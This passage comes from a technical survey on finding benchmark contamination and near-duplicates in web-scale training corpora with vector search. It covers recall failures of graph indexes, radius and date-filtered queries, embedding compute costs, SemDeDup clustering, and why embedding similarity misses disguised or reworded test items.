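Suppose the walk is at distance s from the query, and the query's nearest neighbour is at distance t. By the triangle inequality, the current point is at most s + t from that neighbour. One of its links therefore leads to a point at most (s + t)/α from the neighbour, and so at most (s + t)/α + t from the query. Repeating this step brings the walk down towards a distance of

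t(α + 1)/(α − 1),

which is 3t for α = 2. When α = 1, as in HNSW and NSG, the formula gives no finite limit. On the million-point type of example, the slow version found the exact nearest neighbour in at most two steps, in tests with up to 100,000 points.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful for detecting contamination. If a copy has a cosine of 0.9 to a test item, three times its distance is 1.34, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, so a walk could return an unrelated passage and still satisfy the bound. The limit on the number of links per point also contains the factor (4α)^d, where d is the doubling dimension, another measure of intrinsic dimension. This factor is about 3 × 10³² for α = 2 and d = 36, a dimension close to the estimates for text embeddings. The slow version is also impractical because it took several hundred hours on sets larger than 100,000 points.

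Indyk and Xu designed their sets to make the programs fail, and they leave open whether real data can cause the same failures. Less extreme failures occur on real text. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) embedded 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection for testing search engines, as 768-dimensional vectors. They tuned DiskANN and the cluster-based index ScaNN to an average Recall@10 of 0.9. DiskANN found all ten neighbours for 77% of the queries and none for 4.8%, while ScaNN found none for about 0.9%.

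Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined some of the worst HNSW queries and found that the walk had entered the wrong region and stopped there, as the walk with L = 1 stopped at E. A cluster index checks several regions, so it usually finds a few of the neighbours. If DiskANN failed at the same rate on MBPP, it would return none of the true neighbours for about 47 of the 974 tasks, and each might look uncontaminated.

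### Test items as unusual queries

Benchmarks for vector search often take their queries from the same collection as the stored vectors. In a search for test items, the queries are short questions, while most of the stored vectors represent passages of web text.

Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, measured how recall changes when queries differ in kind from the stored vectors. They tuned three indexes to an average recall of 0.99 for the 100 nearest neighbours. When the queries resembled the stored vectors, between 5% and 19% of them still had a recall below 0.99. They then tuned the indexes on stored vectors and tested them with real queries of another kind, including text searches for images and users' questions to be matched with documents. Between 51% and 99.6% of those queries had a recall below 0.99,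 and between 8% and 96% had a recall below 0.9.

Most of this loss came from tuning on the wrong queries. With 1,000 real queries for tuning, the share below 0.99 fell back to between 4.5% and 19%, except in some cases where the index couldn't reach the target average even at its slowest setting. Someone searching for contamination can also tune on real queries, because the test items are known in advance. They can run brute-force search for a sample of the items and adjust the index until it finds the same neighbours.

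Very close copies may be easier to find than these figures suggest. If the corpus contains an exact duplicate as a separate chunk, the query coincides with a stored point. The proof for the exact neighbourhood graph covers this case, but practical graphs only approximate that graph. An average over 100 neighbours also doesn't show whether the index found the closest one.

Loh and Lee also guarantee recall for each query. The user sets a target recall and a failure probability, and the chance that any given query's recall falls below the target is at most that probability. The only source of chance is the random rotation in the index, so the guarantee also covers unusual queries, provided that nobody chose them with knowledge of the rotation.

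Their method, PQR-Search, computes exact distances in the clusters nearest the query and uses the k-th smallest distance as a cutoff. It then tests the vectors in all the other clusters with RaBitQ-style codes, and reads the original vector whenever the code can't rule it out. Because it checks every cluster, it doesn't miss vectors in the way that E was missed. In tests on up to 100 million vectors, recall fell below the target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials.

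For single queries, PQR-Search took about 2.5 times as long as an HNSW index tuned to an average recall of 0.99. For batches of queries, it was about 26 times as fast as a standard brute-force program. But its work still grows roughly in proportion to the number of vectors, n, because it can't skip whole clusters without examining them, as an ordinary inverted-file index does. Loh and Lee prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no index with a practical amount of preprocessing can give such guarantees on every data set in time of order n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, once the dimension grows faster than log n.

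## How does an index answer radius queries and filtered queries?

The searches in the previous section return a fixed number of neighbours, k. No single k works well for finding duplicates, because the number of matches varies widely between queries. Szilvasy, Mazaré and Douze (2024), in *Vector search with small radiuses*, searched 10 million Flickr photos for matches to 100,000 others. At one radius, 92% of the queries had no match, about 1,000 had more than 80, and about ten had more than 2,000.

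Suppose that, of three MBPP tasks, the dictionary task has 400 chunks within the chosen distance, the sphere task has three, and the binary-string task has none. With k = 10, the search finds 10 of the dictionary task's matches and all three of the sphere task's, or 13 of 403 in total. It also returns 17 chunks outside the distance, seven for the sphere task and ten for the binary-string task. Raising k to 400 finds all 403 matches but also returns 797 chunks outside the distance.

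If an auditor only wants to know whether each task has any match, k = 10 is enough, because the search returns the nearest chunks first. Counting or removing all the matches requires a radius query.

### Radius search on a graph

A graph search keeps a list of the L closest points it has found, so it can't return more than L matches. One could repeat the search with increasing k until the results extend beyond the radius, but *Starling* (2024) points out that this keeps revisiting the same points. *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices* (Manohar, Kim and Blelloch, 2025) instead changes the search so that it stops early when there are no matches and continues when there are many.

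Early stopping is meant to save time on queries that have no match. After a set number of steps, the search stops if it has found nothing within the radius and the point it is visiting lies beyond a second, wider cutoff. This saves time only on some data sets, and it sometimes ends a search that would have found a match. Such misses are serious for an auditor because each affected item looks uncontaminated.

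When a query has many matches, the search can continue in two ways. If every point on the list is within the radius, there are probably more matches, so doubling search doubles L, the list's maximum length, and resumes from the points it has already visited. It stops when the list includes a point outside the radius. Greedy search removes the limit on the list's length but adds only points within the radius. It spends little time on points outside the radius, but it can't reach a second group of matches if every path to it goes through such points.

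The eight-point graph from the previous section has such a gap. For the query (3, 5.5) with radius 2.2, the matches are A and E, both at distance 2.06. A search that starts at E with L = 1 immediately has a full list, since E is a match. Greedy search then checks E's links to B (distance 2.7), F (3.4) and H (5.2), finds all three outside the radius, and stops without finding A. Doubling search instead raises L to 2, which keeps B on the list, and B links to A. It then raises L to 4, which adds B and C to the list. Both are outside the radius, so the search stops and returns A and E.

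Kim, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Work Sharing and Offloading for Efficient Approximate Threshold-based Vector Join*, found that these gaps matter most when queries lie far from the stored vectors, as short test questions may. Their method keeps every point within the radius and a limited number outside it. It raised recall by up to 43% on three image collections where at least 95% of the queries lay far from the stored vectors.

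They also sped up search for cases where the queries are known in advance, as they are for an auditor. If the graph includes the queries as well as the data, each search can start from the query's own links instead of from a distant point. This made searches up to 32.6 times as fast as their best method with separate indexes. Their largest test had 10 million vectors.

### Nine data sets

Manohar and colleagues compared their methods with an ordinary graph search at a fixed L. Only one of their nine data sets, SSNPP, came with a radius for range search. For the others, they chose a radius that gave most queries no matches and a few queries many. They didn't check whether the matches were real copies.

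| Data set | What the vectors represent | Dimensions | Largest size | Queries with no match at 1 million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGANN | Image descriptors | 128 | 100 million | 97% |
| SSNPP | Images | 200 | 100 million | 97% |
| DEEP | Images | 96 | 1 million | 99% |
| GIST | Images | 960 | 1 million | 85% |
| Text2Image | Images | 200 | 1 million | 99% |
| MSTuring | Web search queries | 100 | 1 million | 96% |
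| Wikipedia | Encyclopaedia articles | 768 | 10 million | 89% |
| MSMARCO | Web pages | 768 | 1 million | 75% |
| OpenAI | Scientific articles | 1,536 | 1 million | 70% |

The new methods were usually 5 to 10 times as fast as the ordinary search at equal accuracy, and nearly 100 times as fast in some tests on BIGANN, DEEP and MSTuring. On SSNPP, they were only slightly faster with one million points but at least ten times as fast with 100 million. Greedy search did better than doubling search where matches were dense, because doubling search takes many rounds in those cases.

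The two sets with 100 million points contain image descriptors, one with 128 dimensions and the other with 200. Three of the four text sets have many more dimensions, but each of the four has only one or ten million points. A later version of the study goes up to a billion points.

An index that is good at radius queries can be worse at nearest-neighbour queries. *Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2022) describes an entry called BBANN, which combined a graph with an inverted-file index. It did far better than the baseline on SSNPP, the dataset with radius queries, but had lower recall on the datasets with nearest-neighbour queries.

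### A fixed radius fills up

Manohar and colleagues kept the radius fixed while they enlarged each dataset. In SSNPP, 97,422 of the 100,000 queries had no match among one million points. That number fell to 91,575 at 10 million points and 80,795 at 100 million. At 100 million, 158 queries had more than 1,000 matches each. The share of queries with a match rose more in the Wikipedia dataset, from 11% to 32% as it grew from one million to 10 million articles.

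This is to be expected if the larger set is a bigger sample of the same material. A ball that holds ten chunks from a sample of 10 million should hold about 1,000 from a billion. Some of the new matches may be real copies, but unrelated passages accumulate in the same proportion. A cutoff that returns a manageable list on a sample can therefore return too many matches for a reader to handle on the full corpus.

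### Whose matches count?

Manohar and colleagues measure accuracy by what they call average precision. If K(q) is the set of true matches for query q and K′(q) is the set the search returns, it equals

Σ |K(q) ∩ K′(q)| / Σ |K(q)|,

with both sums over all queries. Despite its name, this is index recall for all the queries taken together. Kim and colleagues use the same measure and call it global recall.

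Pooling matches across queries to compute recall gives the most weight to the queries with the most matches. Suppose a search finds 398 of the dictionary task's 400 matches and none of the sphere task's three. The pooled recall is 398/403, or 99%, yet the sphere task looks uncontaminated. The average of the two tasks' recalls is about 50%.

The same imbalance exists in SSNPP at 100 million points. The 158 queries with more than 1,000 matches have at least 158,000 in total, which is more than the 13,719 queries with one to ten matches can have (at most 137,190), although the latter make up 71% of the queries with any match. An auditor would therefore also want the recall for each test item, or at least the share of items with matches for which the search found at least one.

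Queries without a match add nothing to either sum, so a radius search can abandon them without lowering its score. This affects comparisons of speed. On the OpenAI set, radius search answered about 10,000 queries a second at 90% average precision, while a search for the ten nearest neighbours answered about 5,000 at 90% recall. Manohar and colleagues suggest that radius search may be the easier problem, but 70% of those queries had no match and could be abandoned, whereas a nearest-neighbour search has to find ten points for every query.

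### Many queries, one budget

Vector search is usually only the first stage, and a slower check then decides which of the retrieved pairs are real matches. For contamination, the checker could be a human reader or a language model (an LLM judge). Szilvasy and colleagues checked pairs of photos by matching details in the two images, at 85 pairs a second. Checking all trillion pairs would have taken 373 machine-years, so they limited the total number of checks across all queries to B.

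If 30 checks are divided equally among the three MBPP tasks, each task's ten nearest neighbours are checked, and 13 of them are matches. Using a single radius for all queries, small enough that only 30 pairs lie within it, selects the 30 closest pairs overall, all of which are matches.

The single radius is better if closer pairs are more likely to be real. Let f(r) be the probability that a pair at distance r is real, so that f falls as r grows. The expected number of real pairs found is the sum of f over the pairs checked. If B pairs are checked, this sum is largest when they are the B closest pairs overall, which are the ones a single radius selects. In the experiment, about 10% of the closest million pairs passed a lenient check.

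The argument depends on a given distance meaning the same thing for every query. Szilvasy and colleagues used an image model whose training encourages this, but a text model may not have this property. The argument also depends on every real pair being equally valuable. The 30 closest pairs could all belong to the dictionary task, and an auditor would learn more from one confirmed copy of the sphere task than from the thirtieth of the dictionary task. Reserving a few checks for each item would guard against this.

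### Most results lie near the edge

In d dimensions, the number of evenly spread points within a small radius r grows roughly as r^d. For d = 36, close to the estimates for text embeddings, only about 2% (0.9^36) of the points in a ball lie within 90% of its radius. The other 98% lie in the outermost tenth, where a tiny error in a distance can move a point into or out of the ball. Ordinary recall therefore depends mainly on borderline points, which are also the least likely to be real matches.

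Szilvasy and colleagues instead score a search by the sum of f over the pairs it returns, which they call the range search metric (RSM). They estimate f from a sample of checked pairs. On this measure, an index that uses little memory and computation does nearly as well as one that uses much more. With 16-byte product-quantisation codes and a strict check, the expected number of real pairs was 8,640, compared with 8,960 for the full 2,048-byte vectors. The same compression cut recall of the single nearest neighbour from 0.685 to 0.113. Searching more than eight of the 65,536 clusters also gained almost nothing under the strict check.

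The strict check accepts only obvious matches, which are close enough to be found even after crude compression. With the lenient check, the search with 16-byte codes missed about a quarter of the expected pairs. Reworded test items are probably more like the lenient case, since they tend to be farther from the original than light edits.

Weighting by distance may matter less on other data. Manohar and colleagues tried a simple version and found no weighting that changed their scores much.

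### Limits on date, length and source

An auditor may also want to restrict which passages count. MBPP came out in 2021, so a page crawled before then can't have copied it, although the page may contain an exercise that the benchmark's writers used. Searching only pages crawled after the release excludes those cases, but it still includes older pages that the crawler fetched later. For such filters, each chunk has a few attributes, such as its crawl date, length and source, as well as its vector. Limits on date and length form a box with sides parallel to the axes, as in orthogonal range searching.

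The obvious methods apply the date limit before or after the vector search. Pre-filtering selects the chunks with acceptable dates and compares the query with each of them. This works well if few chunks qualify, but if half of a billion chunks do, every test item requires 500 million distance calculations.

Filtering afterwards means searching the whole index, then discarding results with the wrong date. If one chunk in 1,000 qualifies and dates are unrelated to content, the search has to fetch about 10,000 neighbours to keep ten. It can have to fetch far more when dates and content are related. For example, if a common exercise has thousands of older versions online, the nearest 10,000 chunks may all predate the benchmark.

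Engels, Landrum and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Window Filters*, built an extreme case with 100 clusters, in which each query came from one cluster but accepted only points from another. The methods that relied entirely on filtering after the search did not reach meaningful recall.

Skipping excluded points during a graph search causes a different problem, because the path to a match may run through them. In the eight-point graph, the search for (5, 2) with L = 2 went from E to B to D to G. If D has the wrong date and the search skips it, the search stops at B and never reaches G, even though G is the nearest point with the right date.

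Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, tested 12 methods on up to 10 million vectors. When 0.1% of the vectors passed the filter, searching an ordinary HNSW graph and then filtering the results couldn't reach 90% recall, while an inverted-file index could. When more than half passed, the ordinary graph was competitive with the specialised methods.

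### Indexes that know the dates

Engels and colleagues combine graphs with the idea behind the range tree. They sort the vectors by date, split them in half repeatedly, and build a separate graph for each group. A few groups exactly cover any range of dates, so the search visits only their graphs and never examines a vector outside the range. At a recall of 0.95, the best of their methods was up to about 75 times as fast as filtering before or after the search. The drawback, as with a range tree, is storage. The index took roughly three to eight times as much memory as a single graph.

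Zou and colleagues use one graph with a different rule for dropping links. A link from x to z can replace the link from x to y only if z's date lies between those of x and y. If a filter's date range includes x and y, it also includes z, so the filter can't remove the detour through z. On a million image descriptors, their index answered 5,645 queries a second at a recall of 0.95, about twice as many as a leading index that stores many graphs.

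The kd-tree becomes useful again when a query limits several attributes at once, such as date and length, because these are only two dimensions. *Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search under Multi-Attribute Range Filter* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the data by its attributes with a similar tree and attaches a graph of the vectors to each node. This method was on average 2.46 times as fast as the best earlier one.

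An auditor may not need any of these. Engels and colleagues note that if the date range is fixed, one can index only the vectors within it. All 974 MBPP tasks share a release date, so a single index of pages from after that date would work for all of them. For several benchmarks, an auditor could split the corpus at their release dates, index each period separately, and search only the periods after each benchmark's release.

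These studies of date filters measured nearest-neighbour queries, where filtering after the search can lose matches because older pages fill the k places. A radius query has no fixed number of places. If it returns everything within the radius, discarding the older pages leaves exactly the matches the auditor wants, and the only drawback is the time spent finding the discarded pages.

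## What does a web-scale search cost, and which side should be indexed?

The searches described so far start from stored vectors. For a web corpus, someone first has to run an embedding model over every passage, and this costs far more than looking for test items among the results. A worked example shows how much more, under these assumptions:

- The corpus has 6 trillion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. At 4 bytes a token, that is 24 TB of text.
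- Each chunk has 512 tokens. This gives about 12 billion chunks, over 200 times as many as a set of 50 million.
- Each embedding has 1,024 dimensions, at two bytes per number.
- The benchmarks have 30,000 test items in total.
- An H100, a common data-centre GPU, does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is about 40% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion, a figure from *It's All Training* (2026).

The figure of 4 bytes is consistent with a real sample. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 GB, which included 1% of the Olmo 3 mix and some smaller datasets. Using the 4-byte figure, 1% of the mix would be 240 GB. They list the mix at 6.0 TB, but 1% of that would be only 60 GB.

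### Chunk length and overlap

If each chunk has L tokens and shares o of them with the next, a new chunk starts every L − o tokens, so a corpus of T tokens gives about T/(L − o) chunks. Without overlap, halving the chunk length doubles the number of vectors to store and compare but hardly changes the compute needed for embedding, because the model processes each token once. Overlap increases both the number of vectors and the embedding compute. With an overlap of 256 tokens, the example has 23 billion chunks, and the model processes every token twice.

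A small overlap between chunks is usually worthwhile. Without overlap, a 60-token question at a random position has about a 12% chance of being split between two 512-token chunks. An overlap of 64 tokens keeps any passage of up to 65 tokens whole in at least one chunk, and increases the number of chunks by only 14%. With or without overlap, the true number of chunks is higher than in the example, because most documents end partway through a chunk. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, these leftover pieces add about 3 billion chunks.

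Long chunks need fewer vectors, but they dilute a short test item. As a rough model, treat a chunk's vector as the average of the vectors of its parts. (The pipeline in *ManufactuBERT* (2025) does exactly this one level up, averaging chunk vectors to get one vector for each document.) Suppose a 512-token chunk has eight parts of 64 tokens, and one of them is an exact copy of the test item. The other seven are on a related subject, with a cosine of 0.3 to the item and to each other. The cosine between the item and the whole chunk is then

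(1 + 7 × 0.3) / √(8 + 56 × 0.3) = 0.62.

A threshold of 0.8 would miss this verbatim copy. A threshold of 0.6 would catch it, but a chunk with eight related parts and no copy reaches 0.48, which leaves little margin. In a 128-token chunk with one copied part and one related part, the cosine is 0.81. Real embedding models don't just average, and some may give a question in the middle of a page more weight than averaging would. Still, chunk length can matter as much as the threshold.

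### The cost of embedding

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their 260 GB of text with an 8-billion-parameter model in about two days on eight H100s, or about 384 GPU-hours. The 24 TB in the example is 92 times as much text, so embedding it would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, which is six months on the same eight GPUs or a day and a half on 1,000 GPUs.

The true figure may be higher. A model with N parameters does roughly 2N operations per token, or 16 billion here, so 6 trillion tokens need about 10²³ operations. At the assumed speed, that takes 67,000 GPU-hours. To match the reported rate, the GPUs would have had to run at about three quarters of their peak, which is unusually fast. Perhaps "about two days" was rounded down considerably, or the sample had fewer tokens than its size suggests.

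Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, write that embedding-based decontamination has "prohibitive computational costs" for large datasets. Whether that is true depends on who runs it. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and embedding takes about 2, so embedding a corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it once. For a developer training a model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token, embedding the corpus adds less than 1% to the training compute. For an outside auditor with eight GPUs, the same work would take up a far larger share of the available compute.

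A smaller embedder needs much less compute. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a quality classifier built on a small embedding model took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours to process 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, the example would take 2,400 GPU-hours, about a fifteenth of the first estimate. If the classifier processed only the beginning of long pages, as many small embedders do, searching their full text would take more GPU-hours.

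*Luxical* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, describes an embedder that takes even less compute and needs no GPU. It counts how often each of about two million common five-token phrases occurs in a text, and a small neural network turns the counts into 192 numbers. A pipeline built on it processed 23.1 MiB of text a second, compared with 1.6 MiB for the FineWeb classifier on a GPU. At that speed, one machine could process 24 TB in under 12 days.

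Luxical is less accurate than larger models on close matches. DatologyAI cut 50,000 web documents in half and used each half to search for the other among the 99,999 remaining halves. Luxical ranked the right half first much less often than the larger models did, though it came close to them when the search returned a longer list. Test items would probably be harder still. For example, "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value" contains only five five-word phrases, and a Chinese translation would share none of them.

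A fast embedder could therefore do a first pass, ranking the chunks by their cosine similarity to the closest test item. The large model would then re-embed only the top 3%, which would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Any copy that the fast model ranked below the top 3% would be missed, however good the large model was.

### Half an hour of comparisons

Once the vectors exist, comparing them with the test items is quick. Thirty thousand items and 12 billion chunks make about 350 trillion pairs. Each cosine takes 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions, so brute force needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. One GPU does that in half an hour. Some large embedders produce vectors with 4,096 dimensions, which would raise the time to two hours.

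Moving the data can take longer than the arithmetic. The vectors occupy 24 TB, as much as the text, because a chunk and its vector are each 2,048 bytes. Reading them from disk at 5 GB a second would take 80 minutes.

Even so, the comparison is a tiny part of the total. An index that answered every query instantly would save at most one or two of the 35,000 GPU-hours, and building it would use some compute. Checking the results also takes relatively little compute. If an LLM judge compares each item with its 100 closest chunks, at 1,000 tokens a pair, it processes 3 billion tokens, equivalent to 0.05% of the corpus. A judge with 100 times as many parameters as the embedder would add about 5% to the compute used for embedding, if its answers are short.

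### Index the benchmark and stream the corpus

The vectors of all 30,000 test items take up only 61 MB. This suggests reversing the usual arrangement, in which the large collection goes into the index and the small one supplies the queries:

1. Embed the test items and keep their vectors in the GPU's memory.
2. Read the next batch of documents, cut them into chunks and embed the chunks.
3. Multiply the two sets of vectors to get the cosine of every item with every chunk in the batch.
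4. Record the pairs above the threshold, discard the chunk vectors and return to step 2.

The index here is a plain table of vectors. A tree or graph over the test items could skip some comparisons, but would save only part of the half hour at most. Brute force also finds every near vector. Each new chunk vector is already on the GPU when the program needs it, so the program doesn't have to read anything back from disk.

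The drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold before the search, because the vectors aren't kept. A trial run on a small sample helps with that choice. The program can also keep each item's 1,000 closest chunks, whatever their cosines, which makes only 30 million pairs. If it also counts the chunks in each range of cosines, the counts would show whether an item had many more close chunks than the list could hold.

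### When it pays to keep the corpus vectors

Streaming works well for benchmarks that already exist when the corpus is embedded. When a new benchmark comes out a year later, the auditor has to embed all 24 TB again. Keeping the vectors avoids this. Comparing 1,000 new items with 12 billion stored vectors takes about a minute of arithmetic, plus the 80 minutes to read the vectors from disk. The new items must be embedded with the same model as the corpus, so switching to a better model requires embedding the whole corpus again.

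This is a reason to store the vectors, but not yet to build a graph or cluster index. An index helps when queries arrive one at a time and someone is waiting for the answer, because without one each query would require reading 24 TB. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how its developers embedded their video training clips to filter them and clustered the embeddings to remove duplicates. They then built a search engine on the same embeddings and clusters, and used it to look for problems in the training data. A language-model developer could do the same with text, using one set of embeddings for decontamination, deduplication and everyday debugging.

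### Every chunk against every other

Searching the corpus against itself means comparing about 7 × 10¹⁹ pairs of its 12 billion chunks. This takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or about 11 years on one GPU, which is nearly three times the compute needed for embedding with the 8-billion-parameter model. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the corpus size, embedding would still take more compute than comparing for a corpus below about 2 trillion tokens.

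The square also makes chunk length much more important. The table assumes no overlap and leaves out the time to move data.

| Tokens per chunk | Chunks | Stored vectors | 30,000 test items against the corpus | Corpus against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 47 billion | 96 TB | 2 GPU-hours | 178 GPU-years |
| 512 | 12 billion | 24 TB | 30 GPU-minutes | 11 GPU-years |
| 2,048 | 3 billion | 6 TB | 8 GPU-minutes | 8 GPU-months |

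Here it is worth skipping most of the pairs. One option is to index the corpus and run a nearest-neighbour query for each chunk. Wang, Wang and Xu reported a speed of 2,414 queries a second for a billion image descriptors. At that speed, 12 billion queries would take 56 days on one server. Most developers use a simpler method.

### SemDeDup

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) divides the embeddings into k clusters with k-means and computes cosine similarities only within each cluster. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item farthest from the cluster's centre and removes the rest. NVIDIA still describes this method in the documentation for its data-cleaning software.

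With n points in k equal clusters, the number of comparisons falls from order n² to order n²/k. Abbas and colleagues ran the method with 50,000 clusters on 440 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures. They estimated that clustering cut the number of comparisons from about 190 million billion to 4.6 trillion. The whole procedure took 110 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the time they needed to train an image model on the full set.

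In the text example, 50,000 equal clusters would hold about 234,000 chunks each. Comparing the pairs within them would take two hours instead of 11 years. Assigning every chunk to its nearest centre would take another 50 minutes. Finding good centres takes longer, but needs only a sample of the chunks. With more clusters, comparing pairs takes less time and assigning chunks takes more. On LAION, the total fell from 164 GPU-hours with 10,000 clusters to 101 with 25,000, then stayed about the same up to 70,000.

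Real clusters vary widely in size. Abbas and colleagues found one with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another with about 318,000 copies of an "image not found" icon. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents in web text, with duplicate rates as high as 99.96%. If a single cluster held 1% of the chunks in the example, comparing its pairs would take about ten hours, five times as long as for all the other clusters together. Removing exact copies and near-duplicates with MinHash first, as the *ManufactuBERT* pipeline does, shrinks such clusters and leaves less text to embed.

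On text, Abbas and colleagues used C4, a web corpus that already had most of its repeated passages removed. The closest matches were mostly templates in which only a name or a place changed. Looser thresholds also matched separate advertisements for the same brand of shoes. Small language models trained on the 80% of the data that SemDeDup kept did about as well as models trained on the 96% that an older word-matching method kept.

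### Pairs lost at the borders

SemDeDup never compares two points in different clusters, however close they are. In the eight-point example, k-means produced the clusters {A, C, F}, {B, D} and {E, G, H}. The two closest pairs are E and F, and G and H, both 2.24 apart. SemDeDup finds G and H but misses E and F because they are in different clusters. A larger k reduces the number of comparisons, but it also makes the clusters smaller, so SemDeDup misses more close pairs.

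Abbas and colleagues argue that the loss is small as long as each cluster is large enough to hold most of its points' near neighbours. They cut LAION to 40% of its size using 10,000, 50,000 and 70,000 clusters and trained an image model on each version. Accuracy on a standard test was between 66.6% and 67.1% for all three. This is good evidence that the missed duplicates do little harm to the trained model, but it doesn't measure how many were missed.

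A simple remedy is to put each point in its two nearest clusters. E would then also be in F's cluster, so the search would find the pair. Each cluster would be twice as large, so the comparisons in the text example would take eight hours instead of two. That is still very little compared with the time embedding takes.

### Blocks of 5,000 items

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take a riskier shortcut in *Pythagoras-Prover*. They trained models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. For the easiest part of the training data, two language models each wrote two simplified versions of each of 258,648 problems, about a million versions in all. To remove near-duplicates, Leang and colleagues embedded the problems and split the list into blocks of 5,000, with neighbouring blocks overlapping by 100. They searched for close pairs only within each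 block, using a cosine threshold of 0.75.

They state that the overlap guarantees that near-duplicates on either side of a block boundary still meet in at least one block, but this is true only of items at most 100 places apart in the list. Items 5,000 or more places apart never meet, even if they are identical. Unlike SemDeDup's clusters, which group vectors by similarity, these blocks group them by position in a list, which may be unrelated to similarity.

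The method could still work if the list were sorted so that near-duplicates were always close together, but Leang and colleagues describe no such ordering. If the order were random, two duplicates in a list of a million would share a block only about 0.5% of the time. The real order was probably better than random. If the versions of one problem stayed together in the order the models wrote them, the search would compare them with each other, but it would still miss most matches between versions of different problems far apart in the list. The filter left 331,069 problems, so it may well have removed many duplicates, but we can't tell from that number how many remained.

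The shortcut was also unnecessary, because every pair can be compared without storing the full table of cosines. Leang and colleagues say that memory rules out comparing every pair, and the full table for a million items would take about 2 TB at two bytes per cosine. The Cosmos developers, however, computed their cosines in blocks of 256 and kept only the best match for each video. The million embeddings, with 3,584 dimensions each, take up about 7 GB and fit on one GPU. At the speed assumed above, comparing every pair would take about ten seconds.

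## Does closeness in an embedding space mean that one text copies another?

Leang and colleagues used a filter with a cosine cutoff of 0.75, which discarded about two thirds of roughly a million problems. Whether the discarded problems were copies depends on what the embedding model had learned to place close together.

### What embedding models learn

Most text embedders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, trained two embedders on mathematical statements in this way, with 16 pairs in each batch. For a text a with partner b, this contrastive training raises the value of

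P = exp(20 cos(a, b)) / Σ exp(20 cos(a, x)),

where the sum runs over all 16 partners x in the batch. Raising P moves a towards its own partner and away from the other 15.

Suppose a has a cosine of 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 to each of the other 15 texts. P is then 0.9993, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the 15 texts are about different subjects, the model can reach this value by recognising the topic alone. But if one of them were a near-miss with a cosine of 0.86 to a, P would fall to 0.23, and training would strongly push that text and a apart. Batches drawn at random from a large collection seldom contain such a near-miss.

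The usual tests of embedders don't expose this weakness either. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, point out that texts similar in meaning mostly share wording too in these tests. For example, a query about quadratic equations matches texts that contain the words "quadratic equation".

### Changed numbers and changed wording

Maths problems with similar wording often differ in meaning. The answer to the AIME question about random sets of divisors of 2025 is 237. Changing 2025 to 2024 alters one digit of the text, but 2024 has different prime factors, so the answer becomes 15,825. An embedder would probably still place the two questions close together. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, a 2025 paper, tested 13 text embedders on financial text and found that they consistently handled large integers and decimals poorly, which fits this example.

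Rashid and Kellis compared a competition problem with a different problem, made by reversing only one inequality, and with an equivalent version that used different variable names. The different problem had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the original, and the equivalent version had 0.821. Any cutoff low enough to catch the equivalent version therefore also catches the different problem.

Their data came from a benchmark that Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MathNet*. One of its problems asks for all positive integers n such that adding 1 to any divisor of n gives a prime or another divisor of n. In a heavily disguised version, a theatre manager arranges n seats in equal rows and considers making the rows one seat longer. A near-miss keeps the original's wording but puts the condition on squares that divide n + 1.

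Wen and colleagues ranked 117,088 problems by their cosine similarity to each original. With one of the best embedders, the lightly disguised version came first for 11% of the originals and in the top ten for 97%. The heavily disguised version came first for 0.01% and in the top ten for 54%. First place was rare partly because the collection also contains about three near-misses and two easier paraphrases of each problem, which can fill the top five places. But for almost half of the originals, the heavily disguised version missed the top ten, so it also ranked behind problems that were not variants of the same original. The collection is about 100,000 times smaller than the 12 billion chunks in the previous section's example.

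Rashid and Kellis found that when the right version did not rank first, the text that did shared more surface features, such as wording, with the original in at least 95% of cases. They saw the same effect in written records of a simulated household robot. An embedder's top result for a task was another task of the same type 75% of the time, but only 11% of the time when both the object and the container had to differ. Choosing at random would have succeeded 14% of the time.

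A change of vocabulary can place two texts with the same meaning just as far apart. Ye and colleagues collected 270 pairs of equivalent mathematical statements from different subfields, for example the identity map as defined in set theory and in category theory. The best existing embedder ranked the equivalent statement first for 25% of the 540 statements and in the top 20 for 89%. Statements mostly clustered by subfield. Contrastive training on formal and informal versions of the same theorems raised the share ranked first to 29%, but made the model worse at finding duplicate questions on a mathematics forum.

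Even a verbatim copy can be far from the original if it is part of a longer passage. In the previous section's averaging model, a question that filled an eighth of a chunk had a cosine of 0.62 to that chunk. A translation, like the Chinese version of the dictionary task, can be close to the original or far from it, depending on how well the embedder matches the two languages.

### What one vector can represent

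Some of these failures might seem unavoidable when a single vector has to represent a whole text. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of this kind. Suppose a corpus contains n unit vectors, and for every possible set of k of them there is a query that scores all k at least 2γ above the rest. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

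d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

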